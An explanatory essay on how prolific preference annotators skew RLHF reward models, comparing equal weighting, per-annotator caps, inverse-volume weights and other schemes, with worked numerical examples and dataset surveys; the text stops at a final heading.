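# Capping, Down-weighting or Trusting Prolific Preference Annotators

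## How a few annotators come to outweigh the rest

Preference annotators read two answers to the same prompt, usually written by AI systems, and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train assistants such as ChatGPT through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Whether annotators are paid or volunteers, a small number of them often do a large part of the work. The usual training method counts every choice the same, so the finished assistant leans toward what those people like. Whether developers should correct for this depends largely on how well the busiest annotators judge compared with the others, and on whether they want different things from an assistant.

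### Comparisons and reward models

A comparison is one person's judgement that one of two answers to a prompt is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, gives an example from a public dataset called PRISM. Somebody asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the latest sources are worth checking. The person preferred the second answer. A comparison in this form records the choice but not the reason, so a preference for correct answers and a preference for longer ones can result in the same recorded choice.

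Developers like comparisons because, as Liu and colleagues point out, people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. In the standard procedure, developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. They then adjust the assistant to produce answers with higher rewards, with a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point.

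A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the rewards to the choices. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% probability of being chosen. If the rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward answer has a 73% probability, and if they differ by 2, it has 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every answer's reward doesn't change these probabilities. Training adjusts the rewards to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising a loss equal to the sum of the negative log probabilities of those choices.

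### From volume to influence

Write n_i for the volume of annotator i, meaning the number of comparisons that person supplied, and w_i for the weight that each of those comparisons carries. The loss is then

L = − Σ_i w_i Σ_j log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer)),

where the outer sum runs over annotators and the inner sum over the n_i comparisons of annotator i. Liu and colleagues give the usual version, which has no weights at all and so amounts to w_i = 1. At the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also gave all their comparisons equal weight.

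An annotator's influence share is that person's part of the total weight in the loss:

s_i = w_i n_i / Σ_k w_k n_k.

With w_i = 1, this reduces to n_i divided by the number of comparisons in the dataset, so an annotator who supplies forty times as many comparisons as another has forty times the influence. This follows from adding up comparisons without regard to who made them, whether or not the developer decided it was fair.

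In an invented dataset, 10 prolific annotators supply 800 comparisons each and 100 occasional annotators supply 20 each. Every comparison pairs a detailed answer with a terse one.

| | Prolific annotators | Occasional annotators |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 100 |
| Comparisons per person | 800 | 20 |
| Comparisons in total | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Influence share per person | 8% | 0.2% |
| How often they choose the detailed answer | 80% | 40% |

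The reward model here has only one thing to learn, the gap d between the reward of a detailed answer and that of a terse one. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

σ(d) = Σ_i s_i p_i,

where p_i is the proportion of annotator i's comparisons that the detailed answer won. So the fitted probability is the average of the annotators' preferences, weighted by influence share. In the example it comes to 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72%, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.94 in favour of detail. Trained on the occasional annotators alone, the model would have a gap of about −0.41, in favour of terse answers. The assistant therefore moves toward detail for everybody, although 100 of the 110 people choose the terse answer more often than not.

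Influence share is a rougher guide in a real reward model, which has billions of parameters and handles varied prompts. A comparison has little further effect on the model if the model already predicts its outcome with confidence. An annotator with a tiny share of the total may also determine what the model learns about a subject if no other annotator asked about it.

Two summary figures help in comparing one weighting with another. The effective number of annotators is

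1 / Σ_i s_i².

The effective number of annotators equals the head count when all shares are equal, and it falls to 1 when one person has all the weight. In the invented dataset, the squared shares sum to 10 × 0.08² + 100 × 0.002² = 0.0644, so the effective number is 1/0.0644, or about 15.5 out of 110. If the 110 people were a random sample from a larger population, the pooled result would vary from sample to sample about as much as a plain average over 15 or 16 people.

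The effective number of comparisons is

(sum of the comparison weights)² / (sum of their squares).

This number measures how much information a weighting keeps, assuming the comparisons are independent and equally noisy. With equal weights it is the number of comparisons, here 10,000, and any unequal weighting lowers it. The usual margin of error around the 72% would be less than one percentage point, but that margin applies to the pool of comparisons rather than to the 110 people, whose average preference for detail is about 44%.

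Some theoretical work assumes away the difference between the pooled data and the people who annotate. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), for instance, assumes that a new annotator, drawn uniformly at random, answers each query. Everyone then has the same expected share of the data, so the pooled preferences differ from those of the annotators only by chance. This assumption does not hold for volunteers, who decide how long to stay.

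### OpenAssistant

OpenAssistant was an open-source project to build a public training set for AI assistants. According to *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023), more than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks, and the released dataset has 161,443 messages in 35 languages with 461,292 quality ratings. These ratings apply to single messages, for example a score from one to five for creativity or politeness. The comparisons came from a separate task, in which a volunteer ranked two or more replies to the same message. Volunteers had written most of the replies, and the project trained its reward models on the rankings of these human-written replies.

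The website gave volunteers points for completing tasks, which counted toward daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards and toward higher levels. Harder tasks, such as writing a reply as the assistant, were worth more, and a significant portion of the points depended on how other users later judged the contribution. Volunteers could lose points if others marked their replies as spam. But a volunteer whose work was acceptable could climb by doing more of it, and no rule made later tasks worth less than earlier ones.

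It is hard to know how much of the resulting skew the leaderboards caused. According to *Aya Dataset* (2024), contributions to Aya, a volunteer project that collected prompts and answers in many languages, rose after the organisers introduced a contributor score halfway through. There was no comparison group, so the rise may have had other causes. Part of the skew arises without any incentive, because Aya's annotators tended to be very active just after joining and then drift away, while a smaller group kept going for long periods.

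Köpf and colleagues report that a few "power users" supplied a significant proportion of OpenAssistant's data, and that some users may have automated their entries. They warn that the data probably over-represents heavy contributors' values and interests, in addition to any bias from the wider pool, where most survey respondents were young men. They leave open how much uneven contributions matter when annotators have a clear, general task.

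The project had several volunteers rank the same set of replies, which looks like a safeguard. Its published settings asked for three rankings per set. The organisers merged these into one order with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule also known as ranked pairs. For every pair of replies, the method counts how many rankers put one above the other. It then accepts the pairs one at a time, starting with the clearest majority, and skips any pair that would create a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If two people rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, the method accepts A over C, by three votes to none, before A over B, by two to one.

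Each ranker has one vote per prompt, but prolific annotators vote on many more prompts, so they still have more influence over the whole dataset. Merging the votes on each prompt can even increase their influence. Suppose the 10,000 judgements in the invented dataset came in groups of three, with each group judging one prompt by majority vote. Prolific annotators would hold at least two of the three votes on about 90% of prompts. The detailed answer would win about 81% of the merged verdicts, compared with 72% of the separate judgements, because a majority vote discards the losing side's votes.

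### How concentrated other collections are

Paid work can be just as lopsided. When Bai and colleagues collected comparisons from crowdworkers, roughly 20 of the most prolific accounted for about 80% of the data. The team reviewed only these prolific workers, judged them mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and kept working with the ones they selected. This saved effort, but it also gave people who had already done a lot the chance to do more. Pay and speed may have contributed too. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where requesters usually pay by the task, supplied about 80% of the datasets. They produced data much faster than workers hired through Upwork, whom the team could easily pay by the hour.

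*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports 115 annotators for Anthropic's data. If that count and the 80% figure describe the same collection, the effective number of annotators was at most about 31. It would reach 31 only if the work was split evenly among the 20 prolific workers and evenly among the other 95.

A different way of hiring produced a much flatter distribution in Community Alignment, the dataset that *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* introduces. A data labelling platform hired 3,603 people in five countries at fixed hourly rates. They supplied 233,319 comparisons, an average of about 65 each, with a median of 67. A few dominant annotators would usually pull the average far above the median, so the slightly lower average here suggests that no small group dominated.

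On public voting sites, many people vote once or twice and leave. The best known is Chatbot Arena, where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 votes cast there between May 2023 and August 2024. The most active 1% of voter identifiers, roughly 4,000, accounted for 22% of the votes. They averaged 70 votes each, against about 2.5 for the rest. The effective number of annotators could still be as high as 73,000, so no handful of individuals decides the outcome, whereas 20 people could in Anthropic's data. The 1% would matter if they shared a taste that the other visitors did not. The identifiers come from network addresses, so a school may count as one voter and somebody with a phone and a laptop as two.

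3D Arena, a similar site for computer-generated 3D objects, requires voters to log in. Ebert (2025), in *3D Arena*, counts 123,243 votes from 8,096 users, with a median of 8 votes per user and a mean of 15.2. Only 3.7% of users cast more than 50 votes, which Ebert takes as a sign of broad engagement rather than domination by "super voters". That conclusion may be right, but it does not follow from the 3.7% figure, because concentration depends on the share of votes that the busiest users cast. The published numbers allow the about 300 people who cast more than 50 votes each to account for anything from about an eighth to about two thirds of the total.

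The most extreme cases occur in small communities. Aya's released dataset covers 65 languages, and the median language had 15 annotators. In 12 languages, the five most active annotators wrote everything, and in Zulu and in Sindhi a single volunteer did. The organisers set no quota for individuals. Aya consists of written prompts and answers rather than comparisons, so its figures do not carry over directly to reward models, but they show that a few volunteers can end up doing most of the work when few people speak the language or hear of the project. One person's habits can then affect many entries. *Aya Dataset* mentions a contributor with 3,684 entries in three languages who had misunderstood the format and supplied an extract of text and its continuation instead of a question and an answer.

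Some datasets don't record how many votes each person cast. The French government's compar:IA is a public comparison site with more than 250,000 votes. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) explain that the site requires no account and keeps only short-term session identifiers, which protects privacy and makes taking part easy. It also offers no payment, rankings or badges, so it lacks one of the incentives that OpenAssistant had. But without a lasting identifier, nobody can add up a visitor's votes across sessions, so developers who use the data cannot reliably limit or reweight individuals.

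### Five ways to set the weights

A developer who has a skewed set of comparisons, and knows who made each one, can respond in five ways:

- Count every comparison equally, which keeps w_i = 1 and lets influence follow volume.
- Cap each person, so that no annotator contributes more than a limit C, in comparisons or in total weight.
- Weight people by the inverse of their volume, with w_i = 1/n_i, so that someone with 20 comparisons has the same total weight as someone with 800.
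- Weight people by estimated quality, so that annotators whose judgements appear more reliable count for more, however many they supplied.
- Model each annotator separately, with a reward model that has parameters for each person or type of person as well as shared ones, and so need not squeeze 80% and 40% into a single 72%.

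## The case for counting every comparison equally

Most developers give every comparison the same weight. No other weighting does better if all annotators share one underlying ranking of the answers and their choices stray from it equally often. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry model as assuming that all annotators are identical and that every comparison is an independent sample from the same distribution. Real annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, as Liu and colleagues point out in their survey, but the assumptions may still be close enough for some tasks, such as judging which of two pieces of code works.

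### Why equal weights give the most precise fit

Suppose everyone who compares a detailed answer with a terse one has the same 70% probability of choosing the detailed one. If one annotator chooses it 15 times out of 20 and another 13 times out of 20, the difference is due to chance. A developer who wants to estimate that probability can treat all the comparisons as repeated measurements of one quantity, no matter who supplied them.

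Each measurement contains a chance error, and in an average of many measurements the errors partly cancel. If p is the true probability and w is the weight of a comparison, the variance of the weighted average is

p(1 − p) × Σ w² / (Σ w)²,

where the sums run over comparisons. This equals p(1 − p) divided by the effective number of comparisons, which is highest when all weights are equal. Doubling the weight of a comparison also doubles its error, without adding a new judgement whose error might cancel it. With 10,000 comparisons, doubling the weight of half of them lowers the effective number to 9,000, and discarding half lowers it to 5,000. Inverse-volume weights can cost more than either.

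When everybody has the same preferences, reweighting people also has nothing to correct. Any weighting gives the right answer on average, and unequal weights only add noise.

The argument also holds for models with many parameters. Fisher information measures how much an observation reveals about the quantities being estimated. Liu and colleagues give the formula for a simple reward model, in which the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. The information in a comparison grows with the difference between the two answers' features and is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the first answer wins. This factor is 0.25 for an even contest and less than 0.05 when one answer wins 95% of the time. Nothing in the formula depends on the annotator. Information adds up across comparisons, and in large samples the variance of the parameters from an unweighted fit is the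 inverse of the total. Standard theory shows that no well-behaved alternative has a lower variance.

The lost precision matters more when there are fewer comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons on one question and p at 70%, the standard error is 0.46 percentage points, and it rises only to 0.48 when the effective number falls to 9,000. But a dataset may contain just 30 comparisons on some medical subject. The standard error is then about 8 points, and weights that halve the effective number raise it to about 12.

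The case for counting every comparison equally depends on annotators being equally noisy as well as sharing a ranking. If some annotators are more careless than others, the most precise fit gives their comparisons less weight. Equal counting would have further support if the prolific annotators turned out to be more accurate.

### Practical reasons to keep the default

Weighting by person requires a record of who made each comparison, and many datasets lack one. The French site compar:IA, for example, keeps no lasting identifiers. Pooling datasets makes the problem worse. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. They represent each pair as a conversation, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, with notes on the type of task and what a good answer needs, but no field that identifies the annotator.

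Weights also give the developer more settings to adjust, and those settings can determine the result. In the invented dataset from the previous section, prolific annotators mostly choose detailed answers and occasional annotators mostly choose terse ones. Suppose the developer multiplies the weight of every comparison from a prolific annotator by some factor. The two kinds of answer get equal rewards at a factor of one twelfth, while a larger factor favours detail and a smaller one favours terseness. A developer who tries several factors and looks at the resulting assistants can therefore choose which style gets the higher reward, perhaps without meaning to. Equal weights remove this freedom, although the developer still chooses whom to recruit and when to stop collecting comparisons. Publishing a weighting rule before training would also limit the temptation to adjust the weights to get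 a preferred result.

Volunteers may object if a project discards their work. Somebody who climbed OpenAssistant's leaderboard by ranking hundreds of sets of replies could reasonably expect the project to use those rankings. Volunteers might object less if the project released all the comparisons and down-weighted those from prolific annotators only in training. Some volunteers could plausibly leave, but this is a guess about their motivation, and a project would have to try both policies to find out how many do.

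### What a small team can achieve

*Skywork-Reward-V2* offers some of the best evidence that a reward model doesn't need a large pool of annotators. Liu, Zeng and colleagues, most of them at Skywork AI, used fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the authors. The team made roughly 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months. If that pace held, the average annotator judged at least 4,000 pairs.

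In the first stage, annotators judged pairs under a written protocol. They used search engines and language models for help but made the final decisions themselves. Several language models then labelled more pairs, with up to eight similar human-labelled pairs as examples. The team trained a reward model on the new labels, found the human-labelled pairs it got wrong, and fetched similar pairs for the next round. After eight rounds, the team automatically filtered tens of millions of remaining pairs in the second stage. The team trained the final reward models with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

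An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of an early mixture of 16 million curated pairs, had a higher average score across six benchmarks than the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting data brought almost no improvement. Most of the mixture had passed only automatic checks, which drew on earlier human labels, so the 290,000 figure is not a count of human judgements.

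The annotation method made a large difference. In a separate experiment, the starting model scored 71.0. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised this by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when annotators also had notes on the task and the criteria for a good answer, and to 3.2 with the full protocol, which included outside tools. A few careful annotators with good instructions may therefore be more useful than a larger group without them.

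But those instructions also made the annotators more alike. Liu, Zeng and colleagues had them judge each pair by set criteria instead of their own preferences. The team prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded pairs when an annotator couldn't decide. About three quarters of the pairs counted as objective. The project therefore came close to a shared ranking partly because it chose pairs that people were likely to rank the same way. Its experiments also varied how the data was curated rather than how much each annotator counted, so they support using small teams more directly than they support equal weights.

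The benchmarks have a similar limit. Several test whether the reward model prefers correct answers in mathematics, code or factual questions, and others test general helpfulness and safety. One contains 16,000 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, which comes closer to measuring popular taste, but a model can still score well on it by always predicting the most common preference and failing the same minority each time. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol may miss minority preferences and that a single reward model may not capture the variety of human tastes.

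### When annotators disagree, training resembles a vote

When annotators don't share a ranking, no single set of true rewards underlies their comparisons. The reward model has to combine conflicting preferences, and it does so roughly as a Borda count would. This voting rule scores each answer by the share of comparisons it would win against other answers chosen at random.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying mathematics back to Ernst Zermelo, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, stated the result for RLHF. The proof is short. Training raises or lowers the reward of an answer y until the derivative of the loss is zero. At that point the model's predicted win rate for y matches the actual one:

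average over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Borda(y).

An answer with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate against every rival, so its average win rate, or Borda score, is also higher. Rewards and Borda scores must therefore rank answers in the same order, but their values can differ because rewards can be any number, while Borda scores lie between 0 and 1.

The result holds exactly only if there are enough comparisons to reveal the true win rates, the model can give each answer any reward, and both answers in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. In practice, comparisons are sparse, and a reward model uses the same parameters for many prompts, so a change that improves one reward may worsen others. The Borda count is therefore an approximation to what training does.

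The rule can overrule a majority. Suppose annotators choose among a detailed, a medium and a terse answer. Prolific annotators always rank them in that order. Occasional annotators prefer the medium answer, then the terse one, then the detailed one. The Borda scores depend on how many of the comparisons come from the prolific group:

| Prolific annotators' share of comparisons | Detailed | Medium | Terse | Highest reward |
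|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 | Detailed |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 | Medium |
| 9% | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.45 | Medium |

At 60%, the detailed answer wins most of its comparisons with each of the other two, but the medium answer has the highest reward because it always beats the terse one. The fitted model predicts that the detailed answer beats the medium one only about 42% of the time, although it won 60% of those comparisons.

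This behaviour provides a second argument for the default. Halpern and colleagues explain that a Borda count favours answers many people find acceptable over answers that divide them, which may suit an assistant that serves everybody. Critics reply that the rule favours bland answers. It also doesn't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps most users but badly hurts those who need the money.

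No weighting can fully account for how strongly people hold their preferences. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that when each person supplies one comparison, every method's average satisfaction falls short of the best possible average by a factor of at least about β/2 in the worst case. Here β measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in satisfaction. For a Borda count, the worst-case factor is at least about β. These bounds describe only worst cases, but they show that comparisons alone can leave out information that a fair average would need.

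### Unequal volumes are unequal ballots

A Borda count is easiest to defend when everyone has one ballot, as much of the theory assumes. Gölz and colleagues assume that each person supplies the same number of comparisons. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, average annotators' choice probabilities with equal weight. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) defines an answer's win probability as the fraction of annotators who prefer it.

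Pooled comparisons from volunteers give a different average. If all annotators judge a similar mix of pairs, the Borda score that the reward model follows is

Borda(y) = Σ_i s_i Borda_i(y),

where Borda_i(y) is the win rate of answer y in annotator i's own comparisons and s_i is that person's influence share. With equal weights, people therefore have ballots in proportion to their volume. The prolific annotators in the invented dataset supply 80% of the comparisons, so the detailed answer has the highest reward in the table. They make up only 9% of the people, and one equal ballot each would put the medium answer first.

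Smaller differences in volume can matter when opinion is evenly split. Dong and colleagues describe three answers in a circle, where each beats the next in two thirds of comparisons. No single reward can reproduce this pattern, and the best fit gives all three the same reward. Three equally active groups can produce the circle if they rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. If the first group becomes twice as active as each of the other two, the Borda scores become 0.625 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.375 for C, so the first group's favourite, A, wins.

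Merging several votes on each pair before training changes the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues note that training on the majority vote for every pair produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majorities they win. In the example with detailed, medium and terse answers, the prolific group needs more than two thirds of the comparisons to put the detailed answer first under a Borda count, but only just over half under the Copeland rule if each pair has enough votes.

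Counting every comparison equally gives prolific annotators more influence, but this does less harm if the number of comparisons people label is unrelated to their preferences. The pooled preferences then match those of the whole group on average, though they vary more from one sample of annotators to the next. If prolific annotators prefer different answers, collecting more comparisons in the same way doesn't reduce the bias, because their share of the comparisons stays the same.

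## Capping how much each annotator contributes

A cap limits how many comparisons one annotator can effectively contribute, and doesn't affect anyone below the limit, C. If C is 100, an annotator with 20 comparisons keeps full weight, and one with 800 counts as though they had supplied 100. A high cap changes little. If the cap is low enough to affect everybody, each person gets the same total weight.

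### Three ways to apply a cap

A project can stop offering tasks to an annotator who has made C comparisons. It can also let everybody continue and then keep a random C comparisons from each person before training. Or it can keep all the comparisons and scale down the weights of anyone who went over the limit:

w_i = min(1, C / n_i).

At C = 100, each comparison from a person with 800 has a weight of 0.125, so that person's total weight is 100.

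Stopping people early saves money or volunteers' time, but it is the hardest choice to undo, because a developer who later wants a higher limit won't have the extra comparisons. It also keeps only each person's earliest comparisons, some of which they may have made while still learning the task. Random selection and scaling happen after collection, so a developer can apply several limits to the same data.

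In the invented dataset, a cap of 100 cuts the total weight of the 10 prolific annotators from 8,000 to 1,000, against 2,000 for the 100 occasional ones. Prolific annotators choose the detailed answer 80% of the time and occasional ones 40%, so its fitted probability becomes ⅓ × 80% + ⅔ × 40%, or about 53%. Random selection and scaling give the same influence shares, so they differ only in how much information they keep:

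| Cap C | Probability for the detailed answer | Effective number of annotators | Comparisons kept by random selection | Effective number of comparisons with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 44% | 110 | 2,200 | 2,414 |
| 50 | 48% | 96 | 2,500 | 3,077 |
| 100 | 53% | 64 | 3,000 | 4,235 |
| 200 | 60% | 36 | 4,000 | 6,400 |
| 400 | 67% | 22 | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| None | 72% | 15.5 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

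Scaling keeps more information than random selection because it uses all 8,000 of the prolific group's comparisons to estimate what that group prefers, and only reduces their weight. A developer who trains for several passes over the data can get a similar benefit from random selection by drawing a new set of C comparisons per person for each pass.

Scaling partly addresses the complaint that caps waste the work of experts. As the table shows, random selection at C = 100 discards 7,000 comparisons, while scaling discards none. But scaling still reduces the influence of prolific annotators, whether they are careful or careless. If they are better judges than the other annotators, the reward model loses some of the accuracy their comparisons would have given it.

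Small expert teams need a different approach. In the Skywork project, fewer than 20 people probably judged thousands of pairs each. Keeping a random 100 pairs from each person would have left fewer than 2,000. Scaling down each person's weight would have kept every pair, but with everyone over the limit, it would only have given them equal total weight. Neither method would have made such a small group representative of the wider public.

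Stopping people early works best when a project can recruit replacements. Suppose the project in the example stopped its prolific annotators at 100 comparisons each and found 350 more occasional annotators to make the missing 7,000. It would still have 10,000 comparisons, and the effective number of annotators would be about 357 instead of 64. A paid project can budget for replacements, but a volunteer project may not find any.

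### The limit can decide the result

Somewhere between C = 50 and C = 100, the preferred answer changes. The two answers get equal rewards when the prolific group holds a quarter of the total weight:

10C / (10C + 2,000) = ¼, which gives C ≈ 67.

The reward model scores the detailed answer higher when the cap is above 67 and the terse answer higher when it is below. A developer would probably consider 50 and 100 equally natural caps, yet they produce opposite rankings. Both would push the assistant only weakly, since the reward gap is about −0.08 at 50 and 0.13 at 100. With no cap, the push toward detail is about seven times as strong as at 100.

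A developer could train models with several caps, rather than choosing one before training, and publish all the results so that readers could see which conclusions depend on the cap.

### Trading bias against noise

A principled choice of C depends on what the reward model should estimate. If the target is the average preference of the 110 people, the correct figure in the example is 43.6%, so the uncapped figure of 72% has a systematic error, or bias, of about 28 percentage points. Lowering the cap to 20 removes this bias, but a low cap leaves less information, so the estimate varies more by chance.

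Noise matters most for subjects with few comparisons. The table below gives the typical error for a subject with 100 comparisons, 80 from the prolific group and 20 from the occasional group, using the same weights as before. Typical error is the square root of (bias² + variance), so it includes both bias and noise. The 110 people count as the whole population of interest. Prolific annotators choose the detailed answer 80% of the time in one case, as before, and 50% in the other. Occasional annotators choose it 40% of the time in both.

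| Cap C | Typical error, groups at 80% and 40% | Typical error, groups at 50% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 50 | 9.8 points | 8.9 points |
| 100 | 12.2 points | 7.9 points |
| 200 | 17.4 points | 7.4 points |
| 400 | 23.5 points | 7.8 points |
| None | 28.7 points | 8.7 points |

When prolific and occasional annotators are far apart, the best cap is around 35 to 40, and leaving the data uncapped roughly triples the error. When they are only ten points apart, the best of these caps is 200, and a cap of 20 does worse than no cap. The best cap depends on how much the two groups disagree, which the developer usually doesn't know before collecting the data. It also depends on the subject, so a single C for the whole dataset will be too strict for some prompts and too loose for others.

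### Lessons from differential privacy

Researchers in differential privacy have studied contribution limits in more detail. Differential privacy adds random noise to a calculation so that nobody can tell from the result whether a particular person's records were included. The more one person can contribute, the more noise this takes. *Bounding User Contributions* (Amin, Kulesza and colleagues, 2019) examines how large a contribution to allow.

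They start with a sum in which person i contributes an amount x_i and a cap T limits each amount. The expected error is at most

T/ε + Σ_i max(0, x_i − T),

where ε is the privacy parameter, with smaller values giving stronger protection. The left-hand term is the privacy noise, and the other is the amount that the cap cuts off. Raising T by one unit adds 1/ε to the noise and recovers one unit from every person still above the cap. The best cap therefore leaves about 1/ε people above it. If ε is 0.1, T should equal the tenth-largest contribution, however large or small the others are.

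Amin and colleagues extend the analysis to training a model. Their procedure keeps the first τ examples from each user, and their bound on the error has three parts:

- Bias, because the capped dataset differs from the original one.
- Sampling error, which grows as the cap leaves fewer examples.
- Privacy noise, which grows with the largest share that one user can hold.

In simulations with heavily skewed contributions, the best cap affected only 2 to 8 users.

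That finding doesn't transfer to preference data. Ordinary reward-model training adds no privacy noise, and without the noise term in the bound, a higher limit reduces both the bias and the sampling error, so the bound gives no reason to cap anyone. Amin and colleagues also measure bias against the uncapped data, so by their measure a cap distorts the data when it under-represents very active users. A developer who wants to represent people would regard the uncapped data as distorted. The case for capping preference data therefore depends on treating people, rather than comparisons, as the unit that matters.

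Several other parts of the analysis do apply here. A cap causes no bias if all users are statistically alike, however low the cap is, and the possible bias grows as users differ more. This agrees with the two cases in the table above, although the target there is different.

In differential privacy, sensitivity is the most that adding or removing one person can change the result. A cap on preference data similarly limits the damage that a careless or dishonest annotator can do. If one prolific annotator in the example switched from choosing the detailed answer 80% of the time to never choosing it, the fitted probability would fall by 6.4 points with no cap and by about 2.7 points at C = 100.

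A fixed cap also becomes stricter as a dataset grows. Amin and colleagues point out that more users reach the cap, until all of them appear to contribute equally. If everybody in the example made ten times as many comparisons, the occasional annotators would have 200 each, and a cap of 100 would give all 110 people equal weight. A cap of 1% of the dataset would rise from 100 to 1,000 and leave each person's share of influence unchanged. A percentage cap therefore suits developers who want to keep the same balance between groups, while a fixed cap suits those who want to move toward equal weight as the dataset grows.

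Practitioners often set the limit at a quantile, a point in the ranking of people by how much they contribute. *Click Without Compromise* (2024), on measuring online advertising, counts each person's contributions every day and chooses a quantile as that day's limit. Amin and colleagues tested fixed quantiles on MovieLens, a dataset of 20 million film ratings from 138,000 users, and found that none worked well at every level of privacy. Quantiles can also work poorly when contributors fall into separate groups. In the invented dataset, capping at the median or the 90th percentile (both 20) would make everyone's contribution equal, but capping at the 95th percentile (800) would limit nobody.

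Later papers offer more systematic methods for choosing the limit. *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022) gives a procedure for counts over a fixed set of categories, with error at most about twice that of the best possible limit. *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2025) finds the limits that minimise the worst-case error of an average, without assuming anything about how the data arose. Both methods set the limit partly to control privacy noise, so a developer of reward models could compare errors in the same way but couldn't reuse the resulting numbers.

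### Limits in preference datasets

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is an example of a limit built into data collection. The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and recorded 8,011 conversations between them and 21 language models. They asked each participant for six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that reflected the person's values, and two on something controversial in their community. The stated purpose was to vary the prompts, not to limit prolific annotators, but asking everyone for the same number of conversations also keeps their contributions similar in size.

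Because some participants misunderstood the instructions, lost count or ran into technical problems, Kirk and colleagues marked a balanced subset in which everybody has either three or six conversations, split equally among the conversation types. It contains 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people. Users can choose between this subset and the full dataset, much as they could between a capped and an uncapped version.

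Annotators who complete the same number of conversations can contribute different numbers of comparisons. PRISM participants rated up to four answers to their opening message, which gives up to six pairs, and two answers at each later turn, which gives one pair. A two-turn conversation can therefore produce seven comparisons and a ten-turn conversation fifteen. Six conversations of two to ten turns each could produce between 42 and 90 comparisons if all the models responded and no ratings tied. A developer who wants annotators to have equal influence has to apply the cap to the units used in the training loss.

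Kirk and colleagues limited recruitment by country for the same reason one might cap individual annotators, to prevent the most active from dominating. They recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, whose English-speaking workforce is concentrated in a few countries. All 6,584 eligible workers in Africa, for instance, were in South Africa. The team opened separate studies for most countries, spread places across world regions, and capped open places at 100 for every country except the United Kingdom and the United States. Participation rates still differed widely, with Portugal supplying 7 participants from 3,284 eligible workers and New Zealand supplying 77 from 389.

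More recent collections also use small workloads. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare actions by AI agents that might reveal private information. After small pilot studies, the team reduced each assignment to six pairs. The final dataset has 3,516 annotations from 599 people, or just under six each on average. The team also removed people whose work it judged poor. With so few judgements per person, agreement with others would have been an unreliable measure of quality, but every annotator had to explain their choices in writing. A language model flagged weak explanations, and the team reviewed the annotators it flagged most often.

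*SP-Rank* (2026), a dataset of rankings from Mechanical Turk workers, gave each participant 10 or 12 questions. The number came from the experimental design, in which each person answered in two randomly assigned formats, so it isn't evidence that the researchers were worried about prolific annotators. Some newer datasets still allow wide differences in how much each annotator contributes. In Community Alignment, hourly pay kept volumes fairly even, but the busiest annotator had 249 conversations, while the median was 26.

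Very low limits make some later analyses harder. *ResponseRank* (2025) learns how strong people's preferences are, partly by grouping comparisons from the same annotator. In its experiments on smaller amounts of data, it kept or dropped each annotator's comparisons together, because sampling them individually could have left some annotators with only one. A developer who plans to estimate individual tastes or reliability should therefore be cautious about stopping people early. PRISM's modest workload has not ruled out such uses, though, since *PRISM-X* (2026) relies on the dataset to study fine-tuning for individual users.

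### Subjects with only one contributor

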